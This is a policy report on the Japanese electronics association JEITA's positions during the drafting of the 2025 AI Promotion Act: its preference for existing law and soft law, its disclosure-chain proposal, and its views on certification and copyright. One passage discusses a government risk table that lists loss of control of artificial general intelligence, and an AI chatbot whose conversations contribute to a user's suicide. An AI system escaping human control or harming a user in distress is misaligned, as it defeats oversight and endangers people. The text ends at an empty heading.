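# JEITA's position on Japan's 2025 AI Promotion Act and on binding AI regulation

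## JEITA, the government study group and the 2025 Act

The Japan Electronics and Information Technology Industries Association (JEITA) is the trade association for Japan's electronics and IT industry. While the Japanese government was deciding in 2024 and 2025 whether artificial intelligence needed its own law, JEITA was among the industry bodies that told it what companies wanted. The result was the AI Promotion Act (Act No. 53 of 2025), which parliament passed on 28 May 2025. Its full title refers to promoting the research, development and use of AI-related technology. The Act sets up a planning system within the government and requires companies to cooperate with government measures, but it sets no penalty for refusing.

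JEITA had a small formal role in the process. It had no seat on the study group that did the preparatory work for the law, and it gave no evidence at the group's hearings. It did file written comments on the group's draft report a few weeks before the report became final.

### Who JEITA represents

Two older electronics associations merged to form JEITA in 2000. In its *Profile 2026-2027* (2026), it counted 385 member companies and organisations, 350 of them full members. They make semiconductors, components, televisions, servers and medical electronics, and sell software and IT services. The chairperson of NEC chairs the association. Its vice-chairs come from Sony, Fujitsu, Hitachi, Panasonic, Toshiba and other manufacturers, and also from the travel company JTB and the security company SECOM, because JEITA has opened full membership to every line of business. The membership therefore includes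 both firms that develop AI and firms that mainly use it, which a law can treat very differently.

JEITA has more than 400 committees and working groups, and several bodies have shared the work of writing its AI positions. None of the boards or standing committees on its 2026 organisation chart has AI in its name. The Technical Strategy Board signed the general policy statement, *Toward the Social Implementation of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), which urges active use of AI. Other bodies have signed comments on specific government papers. The Personal Data Protection Committee signed JEITA's February 2021 comment on AI governance, which favoured non-binding guidance over binding cross-sector rules. Seven months later, the Legal and Intellectual Property Board signed its comment on a set of governance guidelines. In April 2024, JEITA added an "AI Project" to strengthen its work in the field.

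According to the Legal and Intellectual Property Board's *Outline of Activities* (2025), expert committees on copyright, patents, trademarks and personal data report to a steering committee, which decides the position issued in JEITA's name. The board's thirty-six participating companies include Panasonic, Sony and the Japanese units of Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Apple, IBM and ByteDance, so not everything JEITA files can be treated as the view of Japanese manufacturers alone. It is unclear whether this board drafted JEITA's January 2025 comment on the AI law. The comment is not among the four opinions the board lists as filed in fiscal 2024, which cover personal data, international standards, competition in generative AI and intellectual property.

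### Binding rules and soft law

A binding rule, or hard law, is a legal duty that the state can enforce, with or without a penalty. Soft law means guidelines, codes and standards that governments expect companies to follow but do not legally require.

The AI Strategy Council and AI Institutional Study Group's *Interim Report* (2025) compares penalties with guidelines. Penalties let public bodies compel compliance, but they can hold back the field they cover. Rules that restrict people's rights must also be precise, so working out their scope takes time and makes them inflexible. Guidelines can keep up with the technology and do less harm to innovation, but they may depend on companies' goodwill. The report also describes a statute without penalties, the middle option that Japan eventually adopted. Under this approach, writing a duty into law is supposed to exert some discipline by itself.

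Until 2025 Japan governed AI mainly through soft law, alongside general statutes, such as the Penal Code and the personal information law, that apply whether or not AI is involved. The central document was the voluntary AI Guidelines for Business, which the communications and industry ministries issued in April 2024. The guidelines set goals and let each company decide how to meet them. Their ten shared principles include safety, fairness, privacy, transparency and accountability, with further items for AI developers, providers and users. The ministries revise the text as the technology changes. The communications ministry's annex (2026) belongs to version 1.2, dated March 2026.

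In an action declaration of December 2023, JEITA (2023) said its member companies would, among other things, cooperate in preparing these guidelines. JEITA also commented on the draft. The two ministries' summary of comments on the draft guidelines lists it among 47 organisations that together sent 441 comments in January and February 2024.

The guidelines' provisions for developers of the most advanced systems follow the Hiroshima Process. Japan launched the process in 2023, when it chaired the G7, and by December the G7 leaders had approved principles for everyone involved with AI and a code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. Both are voluntary, as is the framework for companies to report how they apply the code. Japanese officials have since treated the Hiroshima texts as the reference point for domestic rules, partly because Japan led the drafting and partly because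 a company that meets an international norm at home should have less trouble selling abroad.

### From the May 2024 paper to the study group

A month after the guidelines came out, *On the Approach to an AI Regulatory Framework* (2024), by the government's AI Strategy Team, raised the possibility of going further. It questioned whether self-regulation would reduce risks enough, and noted that Japan lacked the kind of binding rules for large or high-risk AI that the EU and the United States were adopting. It favoured a risk-based approach, with stricter rules where harm is more likely or more serious. It said regulation should be avoided for low-risk developers, many of them start-ups and researchers. For developers of high-impact models, it suggested examining whether a law should supplement the guidelines, with duties to disclose information and to set up internal systems for managing risk.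 One option was "co-regulation", in which a statute would set the basic duties and a specialist body would work out the details with industry.

Binding duties on the largest developers were under consideration in the spring of 2024, and the AI Institutional Study Group (AI制度研究会) took up the question that summer. The government placed the group under the AI Strategy Council, its expert advisory body on AI. At the first meeting, on 2 August, Prime Minister Fumio Kishida gave the group four principles: combine innovation with risk management, keep the rules flexible, make them work with those of other countries, and have the government buy and use AI properly.

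The study group had fourteen members. Yutaka Matsuo, an AI professor at the University of Tokyo, chaired it, and Akiko Murakami, the head of Japan's AI Safety Institute, was deputy chair. Its members included several law professors and practising lawyers, a consumer representative, and people from the Japan Deep Learning Association and a software industry association. JEITA was not on the member list, but two members worked for companies that belong to it. Yuri Nakao came from Fujitsu's research laboratory, and Miho Naganuma of NEC represented Keidanren, Japan's main business federation. The president of Sony's research company also sat on the parent council. These three could have raised views that JEITA shared, but none of them represented it.

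JEITA was also not among the fifteen witnesses the study group heard over three meetings in August and September 2024. Those witnesses were professors, a lawyer, the city of Kobe, an AI research network, a standards committee, Google and eight other companies or corporate groups. Others nevertheless argued for several of JEITA's positions. According to the study group's minutes of 10 September 2024, the AI company ABEJA called for sector-specific rules combined with soft law and existing statutes. Preferred Networks, another AI developer, wanted new legislation only where market pressure fails, and warned that heavy reporting duties would cost start-ups too much. One member of the group concluded that businesses broadly preferred soft law.

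Two days later the witnesses included Google and Microsoft Japan, both of which take part in JEITA's legal board. According to the minutes of 12 September 2024, Google wanted the government to improve existing law and fill only the gaps. Microsoft Japan asked for a duty to notify the government about very high-risk models, backed by licences for the computing infrastructure they run on. Microsoft's proposal went well beyond anything in the eventual Act. Given the disagreement between the two companies, what members said on their own account may not reflect JEITA's position.

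JEITA had other contacts with the people involved. Murakami spoke at a networking event that JEITA organised in October 2024 for thirteen organisations working on AI, according to JEITA's newsletter (2024). The newsletter report is not evidence of lobbying over the law.

### The consultation

The study group discussed its draft report on 26 December 2024, and the government took public comments on it from the next day until 23 January 2025. JEITA's documented involvement in the process was through this consultation.

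The comment form, as seen in a filing by another business group, the Japan Association of New Economy (2025), asked for a page and line number, whether the writer agreed or disagreed, and whether the comment concerned a factual error. JEITA's comments read as separate reactions to someone else's text, as comments in this format tend to, so they are a less complete guide to its thinking than a position paper would be.

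Officials published *Results of the Call for Comments on the Draft Interim Report* (2025) on 4 February. They had received 4,557 comments, of which 4,217 came from 1,868 individuals and 340 from 38 organisations, including JEITA. Hitachi, Fujitsu and NEC, which are JEITA members, also filed separately. More than twenty comments appear under JEITA's name, compared with an average of about nine per organisation, which suggests it was one of the more active participants.

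Many individuals, worried about copyright and deepfakes, said existing law and guidelines were inadequate and asked for regulation with penalties. Some also complained that the group and its hearings had left out the people whose work trains AI systems. Organisations were mainly concerned that government investigations and certification schemes could become too burdensome or expose trade secrets, and they asked for clearer definitions and consistency with rules abroad. JEITA's comments on whether to legislate and what any rules should contain mostly align with the organisations' views.

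According to a note on the record's title page, the secretariat edited some of the comments, and the tables include only the "main" ones. The record does not show which entries were edited. The passages attributed to JEITA are therefore good evidence of what it asked for, but they may not be its exact words, and the absence of a topic does not prove that JEITA did not raise it.

Officials gave most comments, including JEITA's, a standard reply saying they had noted the opinion, often with a line about future policy work. Only a reply promising a correction indicates a change to the text, and JEITA received at least one, for a wording change about AI's benefits. In response to demands for penalties, officials added only that future guidelines should address harmful outputs, disclosure by developers and the transparency of training data.

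The final report came out on the same day as the comments, twelve days after the consultation closed. The group recommended using existing laws first and limiting new regulation to problems that companies' voluntary efforts could not be expected to solve. It still wanted a statute to give a central AI policy body clear authority to ask ministries for cooperation. It also wanted a legal basis for requesting information from companies, including foreign ones, because it thought the government could not investigate AI risks without that information.

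### What the Act does

The Act follows this plan closely. In the official outline, the government justified the Act by saying that Japan was behind in developing and using AI and that many citizens were worried about the technology. The law is short, at 28 articles plus supplementary provisions, and most of it concerns what the state must do.

The Act centres on an AI Strategic Headquarters in the Cabinet. The prime minister heads it, the chief cabinet secretary and the AI minister are deputies, and every other minister is a member. The headquarters drafts an AI Basic Plan, which sets out the government's policies for research, development and use and takes effect through a cabinet decision. The headquarters can request documents and explanations from ministries, local governments and public corporations. It may also ask private parties for help when it finds this "particularly necessary".

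Two articles deal with risk. Under Article 13 the government must draw up guidelines in keeping with international norms, which in practice points to the Hiroshima Process. Article 16 has the government collect information on AI trends and analyse cases in which improper development or use has harmed people's rights. Based on its findings, the government gives companies and others guidance, advice and information, or takes "other necessary measures", which the article does not specify.

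Article 7 is the provision that matters most to JEITA's members. It covers anyone who develops or provides products or services that use AI, and anyone else who wants to use AI in business, so it applies to practically the whole membership. These businesses are to try to use AI actively. In the Japanese Law Translation text of the Act (2025), they also "must cooperate" with national and local government measures, while research institutes and citizens need only "endeavor to cooperate".

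Article 7 is best understood as hard law in form that works much like soft law. It creates a legal duty to cooperate, but the Act contains no fine, no power to issue orders and no procedure for establishing that a company has failed to cooperate. The Act also has no licensing system, no list of prohibited uses and no special duties for developers of large models, so it does not adopt the stricter option from May 2024. A company that ignores official advice breaks no enforceable rule in the Act, though its reputation may suffer. If its conduct also violates the Penal Code, copyright law or the personal information law, the penalties in those statutes still apply.

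Most of the Act took effect on 4 June 2025, with the chapters on the plan and the headquarters to follow within three months. A supplementary provision requires the government to review how the Act is working, in light of international trends and social and economic change, and to take whatever measures it finds necessary. It sets no date for the review and does not limit the measures.

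## Why JEITA put promotion and existing law first

Before the study group started work, JEITA had already commented on two European proposals on AI law and published a policy of its own. It had never opposed AI law as such, but it asked lawmakers to start from existing statutes, add as little as possible, and put at least as much effort into getting AI used as into regulating it.

### Positions from 2018 to 2023

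JEITA's first general policy on AI dates from May 2018. Its 2020 position paper on the European Commission's AI white paper repeated the policy's five points: people should actively use AI, which exists for society; the public needs a sound understanding of it; its adoption requires social institutions; countries should coordinate; and training should be broad. "Social institutions" is a vague term, but JEITA later cited the policy to support the view that AI needs suitable legal regulation.

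The Commission's white paper had raised the possibility of mandatory requirements for high-risk uses of AI. JEITA supported the risk-based approach but thought it too early to define high-risk AI and regulate it. It preferred guidelines for the time being, with regular reviews. It cited medicine and railways, where physical safeguards and operating procedures reduce the danger of the system as a whole and sector laws already apply. If those laws proved inadequate, JEITA wanted legislators to revise them rather than write a general AI rule. It also opposed heavy restrictions on facial recognition in public places, partly because EU data protection law already covered the data. It accepted changes to liability rules only where the existing rules had significant and demonstrable defects.

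In September 2022 the Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive on compensation for harm caused by AI. JEITA (2022) welcomed the proposal. In the Japanese text of its comment, JEITA said that suitable legal regulation and social institutions were necessary for society to adopt AI widely. In the English text, the version it submitted, JEITA asked only that rules be "well-designed". It also wanted a clearer and narrower definition of the damage covered, and a duty on users to install software updates and security patches. These changes would have narrowed the directive and moved some responsibility from suppliers to users. The comment is good evidence that JEITA could accept AI legislation, but it does not show that JEITA wanted more.

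The general policy that JEITA revised in December 2023 keeps active use of AI as its first principle. In it, JEITA also asks for legislation as a "safety net" where existing laws and guidelines are not enough, but warns against over-regulation. It wants "agile governance", meaning rules that the authorities expect to revise as the technology changes.

Interviews suggest that this reflected member companies' own views. *Future Prospects from a Survey of Japanese Businesses' and Citizens' Views on AI Regulation* (2024), a University of Tokyo working paper, reports interviews by the legal scholar Ryo Ogawa. In February 2023 Ogawa interviewed staff from NEC and nine other companies on JEITA's technology policy committee, and added three medical start-ups. Seven of the thirteen companies favoured rules proportionate to risk. Six worried that strong legal regulation could hold back innovation,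 while three thought that regulation could push companies to innovate to comply. The interviewees were not giving official company positions, NEC supported the research, and Ogawa did not ask every company every question. The counts are therefore only a rough guide, but they are consistent with JEITA's members accepting some law while fearing badly made law.

### What JEITA wanted the government to promote

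JEITA's case for promotion was mainly economic, and it made that case most fully in *Strengthening Industrial Competitiveness and Realising Society 5.0*, its recommendation of 31 March 2025 for Japan's next science and innovation plan. ("Society 5.0" is the government's name for a society that joins digital and physical systems to solve social problems.) Japan runs a growing deficit in digital services, and JEITA wanted to reverse it by building on Japanese companies' strengths, such as components, robotics and factory data. It expected world demand for generative AI to reach 211 billion dollars in 2030, about twenty times the 2023 level, with especially fast growth in manufacturing. On this view, Japan needs to develop competitive AI but can also gain a great deal by using AI thoroughly in industries where it is already strong.

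This helps to explain a small wording change that JEITA requested in the consultation. The study group's draft aimed to make Japan a country where the "research, development and implementation" of AI was easy. JEITA suggested "research and development and application to business" instead, because it mattered how society and industry used the technology. Officials only noted the comment, but the final report aimed to make Japan the easiest country in the world in which to "develop and use" AI. The officials' list of main revisions omits this change, so it is unclear whether JEITA's comment prompted it.

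JEITA's influence is clearer in another passage. The draft credited AI with improving efficiency and convenience. JEITA proposed adding that people also expected AI to contribute to new scientific discoveries and complement human creativity, and the study group used JEITA's wording in the final text.

JEITA's other promotion requests in the consultation record were more practical:

- It wanted special AI zones in which companies could try out systems such as self-driving vehicles, so that they could run proof-of-concept projects more easily.
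- It wanted Japan to recruit skilled people from abroad as well as train its own. It added that employers would need a culture ready to receive them and work that used their abilities.
- It wanted guidelines on government purchasing of AI to help domestic AI companies, including start-ups.

Officials noted all three. The final report's passage on AI talent still covers only training. JEITA raised recruitment again in its March 2025 recommendation and also asked for more flexible share-based pay. In its 2023 policy, JEITA had already identified securities law, company law and tax as obstacles to such pay, and therefore to attracting people from other countries.

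In its comments on the new central AI policy body, JEITA said that private companies do much of the research and most of the work of putting AI to use, so the government should support, coordinate and prepare the legal framework. The body should make ministries act together, taking companies' views into account. JEITA had said in its 2023 policy that Japan could hardly assemble the computing power and data for large AI models without government support. It wanted public money and easier rules, but it did not want the government to direct what companies developed.

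In its March 2025 recommendation, a month after the government sent the AI bill to parliament, JEITA asked for looser regulation, simpler procedures and places to run trials, so that new technology could reach the market faster. It called for a combination of hard and soft law and warned that excessive restraint would stop innovations at an early stage. It also acknowledged that companies and others sometimes start using a new technology in areas that existing law covers unclearly or not at all, with unexpected effects. Anyone who argues for relying on existing law has to explain how to deal with those areas.

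### A test for new law

JEITA did not publish a single procedure for deciding when Japan needed a new AI law. But two of its consultation comments, read together, amount to one:

1. Rank the risks, so that attention goes first to the serious ones.
2. Apply the law that already exists, on the assumption that it deals with part of the problem.
3. For the high risks, identify what that law fails to cover and where its application is hard to judge, and give those cases priority.
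4. If the government still wants to regulate by statute, have it state why it cannot expect companies' voluntary efforts to solve the problem.

The Japan Association of New Economy gave an example of the second step. EU law classes AI that assesses people's creditworthiness as high-risk. The association argued that Japan's instalment sales and moneylending laws already regulate this business, so a new AI law should leave it out. On this reasoning, high risk alone does not justify a new statute.

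Not every gap found in the third step requires a new law. JEITA pointed out that some sector laws are based on the assumption that a human performs a certain task. It asked the government to discuss what happens when AI takes over the task, and then to issue guidelines. These would show companies how officials interpret the existing law.

The study group's draft report had already proposed a limit on new regulation. In the fourth step, JEITA also wanted the government to give its reasons openly in each case, which would put the burden of proof on those who wanted a rule. The telecoms company SoftBank similarly asked for concrete facts showing the need for any new law. Officials noted these comments but made no commitments.

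This step would be difficult to apply because someone has to decide what counts as sufficient voluntary effort, and companies hold much of the relevant information. In its action declaration, last updated in March 2025, JEITA says that member companies will set up their own AI governance and sincerely carry out their responsibilities. The declaration links to examples such as Toshiba's AI governance statement and NEC's policy on AI and human rights. But it contains no common standard for judging whether a company has kept these promises, so a government that had to prove voluntary effort had failed would first need to set one.

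### Why the test pointed to loss of control of AGI

The study group's draft included a table of fourteen risks, each with an example and the main laws that applied. For deepfakes, these were the Civil Code, several Penal Code offences and the law against child pornography; for faulty products containing AI, they included vehicle, medical and product liability laws. Only two risks had "none" listed under applicable laws. One was harmful interaction between humans and AI, such as when a person becomes absorbed in conversations with an AI, despairs of life and commits suicide. The other was loss of control of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a possible future AI that could do a wide range of tasks at a human level.

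JEITA said that if the government considered new legislation, it should focus on new risks such as these two. This is surprising for an electronics industry body, because loss of control of AGI is among the most speculative risks in the table, and people who raise it often want far stricter regulation than JEITA did.

However, the position follows from the test. If existing law comes first and new law only fills gaps, the obvious candidates for new law are the risks for which JEITA's table listed no existing law. JEITA's comment applied only if the government decided to legislate at all. It did not ask for an AGI law or predict that AGI would escape control. The approach would also have spared most of its members' current products from new duties, because the table listed existing statutes for nearly every other risk. That may have been part of its appeal, though JEITA did not give it as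 a reason.

The study group soon added the Basic Act on Suicide Prevention to the entry for human–AI interaction, at an individual's suggestion. In the final table, loss of control of AGI is the only risk with no law beside it. If JEITA's criterion had been applied mechanically, that one addition would have cut its list of priorities for new law by half.

This exposes a weakness in using the table to find gaps. JEITA's third step requires judging whether existing statutes are adequate, and the table shows only which ones are relevant. The suicide-prevention law is a framework for public policy on suicide, and it sets no rules for how a chatbot company designs its product or responds to a user in distress. For AI's environmental burden, the table lists the law on global warming countermeasures but does not show whether that law limits the electricity that AI development consumes.

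The first and third steps can also produce conflicting priorities. Ranking by present harm would put deepfakes ahead of loss of control of AGI, because deepfakes were already hurting people and loss of control had hurt nobody. Ranking by missing statutes would reverse that order, since many laws applied to deepfakes and none applied to loss of control. JEITA asked for both methods but did not explain how to combine them.

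### Two comments that test the argument

In the draft, the study group argued for caution about new rules partly because Japanese companies are generally thought to be especially conscious of obeying the law. It wrote that a new regulation might therefore make them hesitate more than necessary to develop new services, and Japan would lose competitiveness.

JEITA objected to this argument even though it supported the light regulation JEITA wanted. It said that foreign companies supply much of the generative AI that people use in Japan, so the government should not necessarily base its reasoning on the nature of domestic firms. It also thought the passage could imply that foreign companies had lower ethical standards, when many had higher ones than Japanese companies. JEITA probably objected partly because several foreign AI companies take part in its legal board. But the objection is also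 reasonable, because the study group cited no evidence in that passage for its view of Japanese companies. The group kept the passage in the final report.

The group's view has some support. Two of the companies Ogawa interviewed said that Japanese firms show little drive to overcome regulation through innovation, and that their concern for reputation and product safety makes innovation harder. But two companies' views are weak evidence for a generalisation about Japanese firms. JEITA could argue against new rules without that generalisation, but it would have to do more work to show how particular rules would burden particular companies, whatever their nationality.

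JEITA's other comment was about the study group's point that laws with penalties are inflexible. JEITA proposed adding that such laws also make it hard to respond quickly to international developments and new technology, reasoning that they lack the advantages of soft law. Officials noted the suggestion without promising a change, and the final report keeps the original point.

JEITA lost little by this, because the group's text already credited guidelines with that advantage a few lines later. The proposed wording also overstates the contrast. A statute that fixes technical details may well become outdated, but the "co-regulation" that the government considered in May 2024 would have kept such details out of the statute. The need for speed is a good reason to keep technical details out of a statute, but a weaker reason to keep duties out.

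### The public demand for penalties

JEITA would have begun with guidelines and added law only after someone had shown a need for it. Many individuals started from the opposite assumption. They sent 975 comments on the part of the draft about law and soft law, more than on any other part. In the comments that officials published, several people supported the demand for penalties with examples of harm that guidelines had not prevented: deepfake pornography, threats against artists by users of generative AI, and automated programs that collect data so indiscriminately that they disrupt other people's businesses. They argued that companies could not be left to deal with this voluntarily. One person wanted a duty to label AI-generated material from the start, with penalties and rules relaxed as AI improved.

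People who answer a government consultation are not a representative sample, but surveys that the study group quoted also found support for regulation. In a KPMG survey of seventeen countries, 77% of Japanese respondents thought AI needed regulation. Only 13% thought current rules were enough to make its use safe, the lowest share among the seventeen. In a separate Japanese survey of 4,000 people, 66% wanted the government to strengthen legal measures against misuse of AI and AI-related crime.

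These figures show a demand for more law, but not for any particular kind. Ogawa also held group interviews with twelve members of the public in November 2022. The participants wanted legal protection of personal data and some control over how companies develop AI, but thought regulation should not block innovation. Twelve people are too few to represent the public, but their views were closer to JEITA's than the views of the individuals who demanded penalties were.

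Officials promised these individuals that they would consider further guidelines. They also pointed to a passage saying that the government should examine whether it needs rules for AI that is likely to seriously harm people's basic rights. They said that the Penal Code and other laws already dealt with misuse, and they added cases to the final report. One person had put a celebrity's face on a performer in a sexual video, which was defamation and copyright infringement. Another had used generative AI to write a computer virus, and a third had used AI to invent a woman in order to defraud people of money.

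The cases support part of JEITA's argument. Prosecutors can use existing criminal law against people who commit familiar offences with AI, and promises by JEITA's members would do little to stop such people. But many of the individuals wanted duties on the companies that build and offer the tools, to make the harm less likely. Prosecuting an offender does not show that the developer did enough. The individuals had addressed that question with the kind of reason that JEITA's fourth step requires, and the officials did not say in their reply whether it was sufficient.

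The Japan Association of New Economy opposed penalties more firmly than JEITA did. It said penalties could discourage innovation and research, and that the government should instead make the rules effective through certain duties and responsibilities. It wanted soft law as the basis, with minimal hard law. The Act's duty to cooperate, which carries no penalty, is close to this approach. None of the comments published under JEITA's name rules out penalties. JEITA wanted officials to describe the disadvantages of penalties more fully, but under its test they would in principle be acceptable if the government could show that existing law and voluntary effort had failed.

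## The conditions JEITA set for any AI rules

JEITA's test concerned whether Japan needed a new rule, but about two-thirds of its consultation comments dealt with what a rule should look like once the government had decided to write one, in a statute or in guidelines. Their common concern is the work a rule creates: who has to do it, how much of it the danger justifies, and whether a company selling in several countries has to repeat it in each.

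### Disclosure along the supply chain

The study group divided the AI business into three roles. A developer gathers data and trains a model, a provider builds the model into a system or service, and a user uses that system or service. In the consultation record, JEITA proposes that necessary information should pass one way, from developer to provider to user. The user would then act on it, for example by respecting a list of prohibited uses. JEITA also proposes that any legal duty to disclose should fall on whoever holds the information.

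JEITA reasoned that businesses have different roles and that a company would struggle to supply information from beyond its own place in the chain. It had made a similar point in February 2021, when it asked the industry ministry to state clearly who should put AI governance into practice.

Suppose a model maker sells access to a language model, a software integrator uses it to build a tool that summarises patient records, and a hospital buys the tool. The model maker knows what data it used and how the model performed in tests, and it warns the integrator that the model is unreliable with drug doses. The integrator trains the model further on medical text, tests the finished tool, and tells the hospital that staff must not use it to set doses. The hospital has to make sure staff follow that rule. If a law required disclosure about the original training data, the duty would fall on the model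 maker, because the integrator never saw that data. Questions about the extra medical training would go to the integrator.

This is a sensible way to assign duties. The study group had pointed out that a provider's further training can change what a system does, and therefore its risks, so the model maker cannot be responsible for the finished tool. But the hospital will be the first to see how the tool fails with real patients, and it cannot pass that knowledge back if information flows strictly one way. The integrator will also have little to pass on if the model maker discloses little. As a partial remedy, the IT services company NTT Data suggested making some disclosure from developers to providers compulsory and letting the purpose of each service determine what providers tell users.

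JEITA also wanted users to receive the information they needed to judge risk. Officials replied to both comments by promising a revision. They gave the same reply to three other comments, which all sought more protection for people whose work or data is used to train AI. In the final report, the study group added that the government's future guidelines should consider having developers disclose and share information about an AI system and its risks. This is consistent with JEITA's chain, but the study group did not adopt JEITA's one-way flow or its principle about who should bear a duty.

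### The rights holders' demands

JEITA's chain leaves out a newspaper whose articles a developer has used for training, because the newspaper is not a customer of anyone in the chain. Two of those three comments came from industries in this position. The Recording Industry Association of Japan wanted AI companies to keep records of the works they used for training, so that interested parties could obtain the information quickly. The Japan Newspaper Publishers & Editors Association wanted a duty to disclose training data. It pointed to EU copyright law, which lets rights holders opt out of training under certain conditions. According to MLex's *Japan AI policy needs stronger copyright protection, says media group* (2025), the newspaper association also called for urgent changes to copyright law and was particularly concerned about foreign AI operators.

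The disagreement began before the consultation. Article 30-4 of the Copyright Act in principle lets developers collect works for AI training without permission. On 1 November 2023, JEITA told the government's intellectual property office that the article needed no amendment because it had contributed greatly to AI development. JEITA acknowledged creators' worries but said they arose mainly in content and media, and asked the government to consider fields where they might not arise, such as manufacturing and logistics. A day later, the newspaper association asked for a revision that would at least let copyright holders refuse, or require developers to get permission. It argued that nobody had anticipated the harmful effects of generative AI when the article became law.

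JEITA and rights holders wanted disclosure for different purposes. JEITA wanted customers to be able to use a product safely, and a hospital, for example, does not need a list of the newspaper articles an AI system was trained on to do that. Rights holders need to know whether someone has used their work, since otherwise they can hardly enforce a right to refuse or to charge. A rule that fully met JEITA's condition could therefore give rights holders none of the information they need.

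The study group made a small concession to rights holders, adding that the guidelines should consider supporting "appropriate transparency" of training datasets, which falls well short of a duty to disclose them. The draft guidelines of December 2025 then limited disclosure to what was "technically possible". The Japan Newspaper Publishers & Editors Association wanted to delete that limit and make necessity the only test for disclosure. In its *Statement on Protecting News Content in Generative AI* (2025), it again insisted on consent for training. JEITA and the recording industry were still submitting papers in April 2026, when the government's panel on intellectual property in the AI era (2026) held hearings on a code covering the subject.

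### Safety evaluation and certification

JEITA was worried that the government might hold low-risk uses of AI to the same standard as high-risk ones. The study group had recommended safety evaluation without explaining how the levels of risk differed. JEITA asked for concrete definitions of high-, medium- and low-risk uses, with evaluation criteria and countermeasures for each, and simpler checks for low-risk uses. It gave medical care and self-driving as examples of high risk and marketing support as an example of low risk.

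A wrong diagnosis or a late braking decision can kill someone, so AI systems that make these decisions are worth testing on many kinds of patients or roads before release. Bad advertising copy may lose a company some sales, and an employee can read it before it goes out. Requiring the same tests for AI marketing tools would make them more expensive and improve safety very little.

JEITA gave no example of a medium-risk use, the hardest category to define. "Marketing support" could also include software that chooses which customers receive a loan offer, and such software might discriminate. The definitions would therefore have to depend on what a tool decides, not just on a label such as "marketing". In 2020, JEITA had thought it too early to define high-risk AI for regulation. By 2025 it had a reason to want definitions, because without them a company with a harmless product could not claim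 lighter treatment.

Officials noted the comment. In its December draft, the study group had already suggested setting evaluation levels according to the user and the purpose. It kept that passage in the final report but did not define any levels.

JEITA favoured using the AI standards of ISO and IEC, the two main international standards bodies, but did not think a company always needed a certificate to show that it met them. It wanted companies to have discretion based on the size of the risk. If Japan did create a certification scheme, JEITA wanted it to match international standards as far as possible, with guidance and subsidies for smaller firms. Officials noted these requests too.

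JEITA's standardisation policy committee told an industry ministry panel on 23 January 2025, the day the consultation closed, that certifying products country by country was becoming more expensive for companies. A company that replaced one component could have to certify the whole product again, even if the new component met the same standard. AI and cybersecurity standards were adding tests, and companies had to wait for a booking because Japan had few test sites. The committee wanted Europe and China to accept certificates from Japanese bodies. It also wanted those bodies to be more active, because European ones were leading the work on certification for the EU's AI Act. JEITA therefore objected to costly, purely national schemes, but saw commercial value in certification that other countries would accept.

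The study group had written that, if useful third-party certification emerged, people might be able to use it to evaluate AI's safety. JEITA suggested writing that it was "desirable" to make AI's safety possible to judge. JEITA presented this as a clarification, but it would have made the passage slightly more favourable to certification. Officials kept the original wording and explained that the passage described a possibility, without judging whether it was desirable.

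### Incidents and trade secrets

JEITA wanted companies to be able to report incidents caused by AI to a single desk instead of to several authorities. It suggested the existing arrangements for personal data incidents as a possible model. However, the legal services company Bengo4.com said that strict reporting duties under the personal information law had sometimes delayed companies' response to their own customers.

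JEITA and Hitachi also asked for stronger protection of trade secrets when the government investigates an incident or publishes information, because a secret loses much of its value once it leaks. The study group had already written that the government should respect trade secrets while remaining accountable to the public. Officials noted the request, and the wording did not change.

But the study group also wanted the government to find the causes of serious incidents and publicise what it learned. If the hospital's tool omitted a patient's allergy because of a flaw in the integrator's training method, other hospitals would need to know about the flaw, but the method might be a trade secret. Officials could publish the fault and the remedy and withhold the method, but JEITA's published comments include no rule for deciding how much detail is enough.

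### Guidelines and the cost of following them

JEITA wanted any new government guidelines to set only a broad direction, because the AI Guidelines for Business already contained detailed advice. Amazon and other organisations also warned against duplication. JEITA asked for public comment on the new text and a fair hearing for everyone affected. It thought guidelines based on a few parties' views, without regard for what was practical, could hinder the use of AI and make companies less likely to follow them.

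JEITA wanted statutes, by contrast, to set requirements as precisely as possible, since vague ones could damage competitiveness. The two requests are compatible if guidelines are advisory and only statutes are binding. They are harder to reconcile with the Act, which combines a legal duty to cooperate with guidelines that may not set an exact standard.

Officials noted all of these comments, though the additions about disclosure and training data made the planned guidelines slightly more specific. The government held the public consultation that JEITA wanted, but the first round, held in November 2025 on outlines of the guidelines and the AI Basic Plan, lasted less than a week. The newspaper association questioned whether the government intended to respect the public's opinions.

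JEITA also insisted that businesses of every size should be able to comply. A rule that only large companies could afford to follow would in effect keep new competitors out. JEITA had shown the same concern in September 2021, when it asked the industry ministry to help small firms and start-ups understand AI better. Its concern for smaller businesses is more credible because its large members might gain from keeping new competitors out, although they would also save money if compliance were cheaper.

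The study group's draft already included almost the same condition, so nothing changed. JEITA did not choose between light rules for everyone and lighter rules for small firms. A single rule that the smallest firm can comply with may require too little of the largest developers, whom the government had considered treating separately in its May 2024 paper. The Japan Association of New Economy pointed out that soft law is also difficult for start-ups with few staff, because guidelines leave each company to work out its own response. It asked for examples suited to companies of different sizes.

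### Fit with other countries' rules

Several of JEITA's requests were about terminology. Two official Japanese documents translated the EU's term "general-purpose AI model" differently, so JEITA asked for a single translation or a proper glossary. It also wanted the study group's definitions of the parties involved to take account of the EU's AI Act. The study group's final report calls the company that trains a model a "developer", but in its description of EU law, duties such as disclosing training data fall on the "provider" of a general-purpose model, which would normally be the model maker. A Japanese company could easily misread which duties were its own. Officials noted both comments, but the study group's three roles stayed the same.

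JEITA wanted Japanese rules to apply to foreign companies, as the personal information law does, and to be consistent with how the EU's AI Act does so. Fujitsu, SoftBank and a national association of consumer advisers made similar requests. SoftBank feared that some foreign firms would weigh the penalties against the profits, enter legal grey areas and drive out Japanese competitors. The study group had already argued in its draft for covering foreign firms, partly to avoid putting domestic ones at a disadvantage.

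Foreign firms may not comply with rules even when the rules cover them. In November 2025, a member of the government's intellectual property panel worried that only domestic companies would feel bound by voluntary transparency guidelines, while the largest platforms would ignore them or just explain why they were not complying. JEITA's preference for soft law therefore makes the equal treatment it wanted harder to achieve.

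To avoid duplicate paperwork, JEITA and the AI Governance Association, another industry body, suggested that global companies could use their Hiroshima Process reports to meet Japanese expectations. Microsoft argued for similar reuse. JEITA also suggested that technical requirements could refer to international or Japanese industrial standards. It expected compatible rules to help Japanese companies sell abroad and give people in Japan access to good foreign products. Officials noted these comments.

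### Training compute as a threshold

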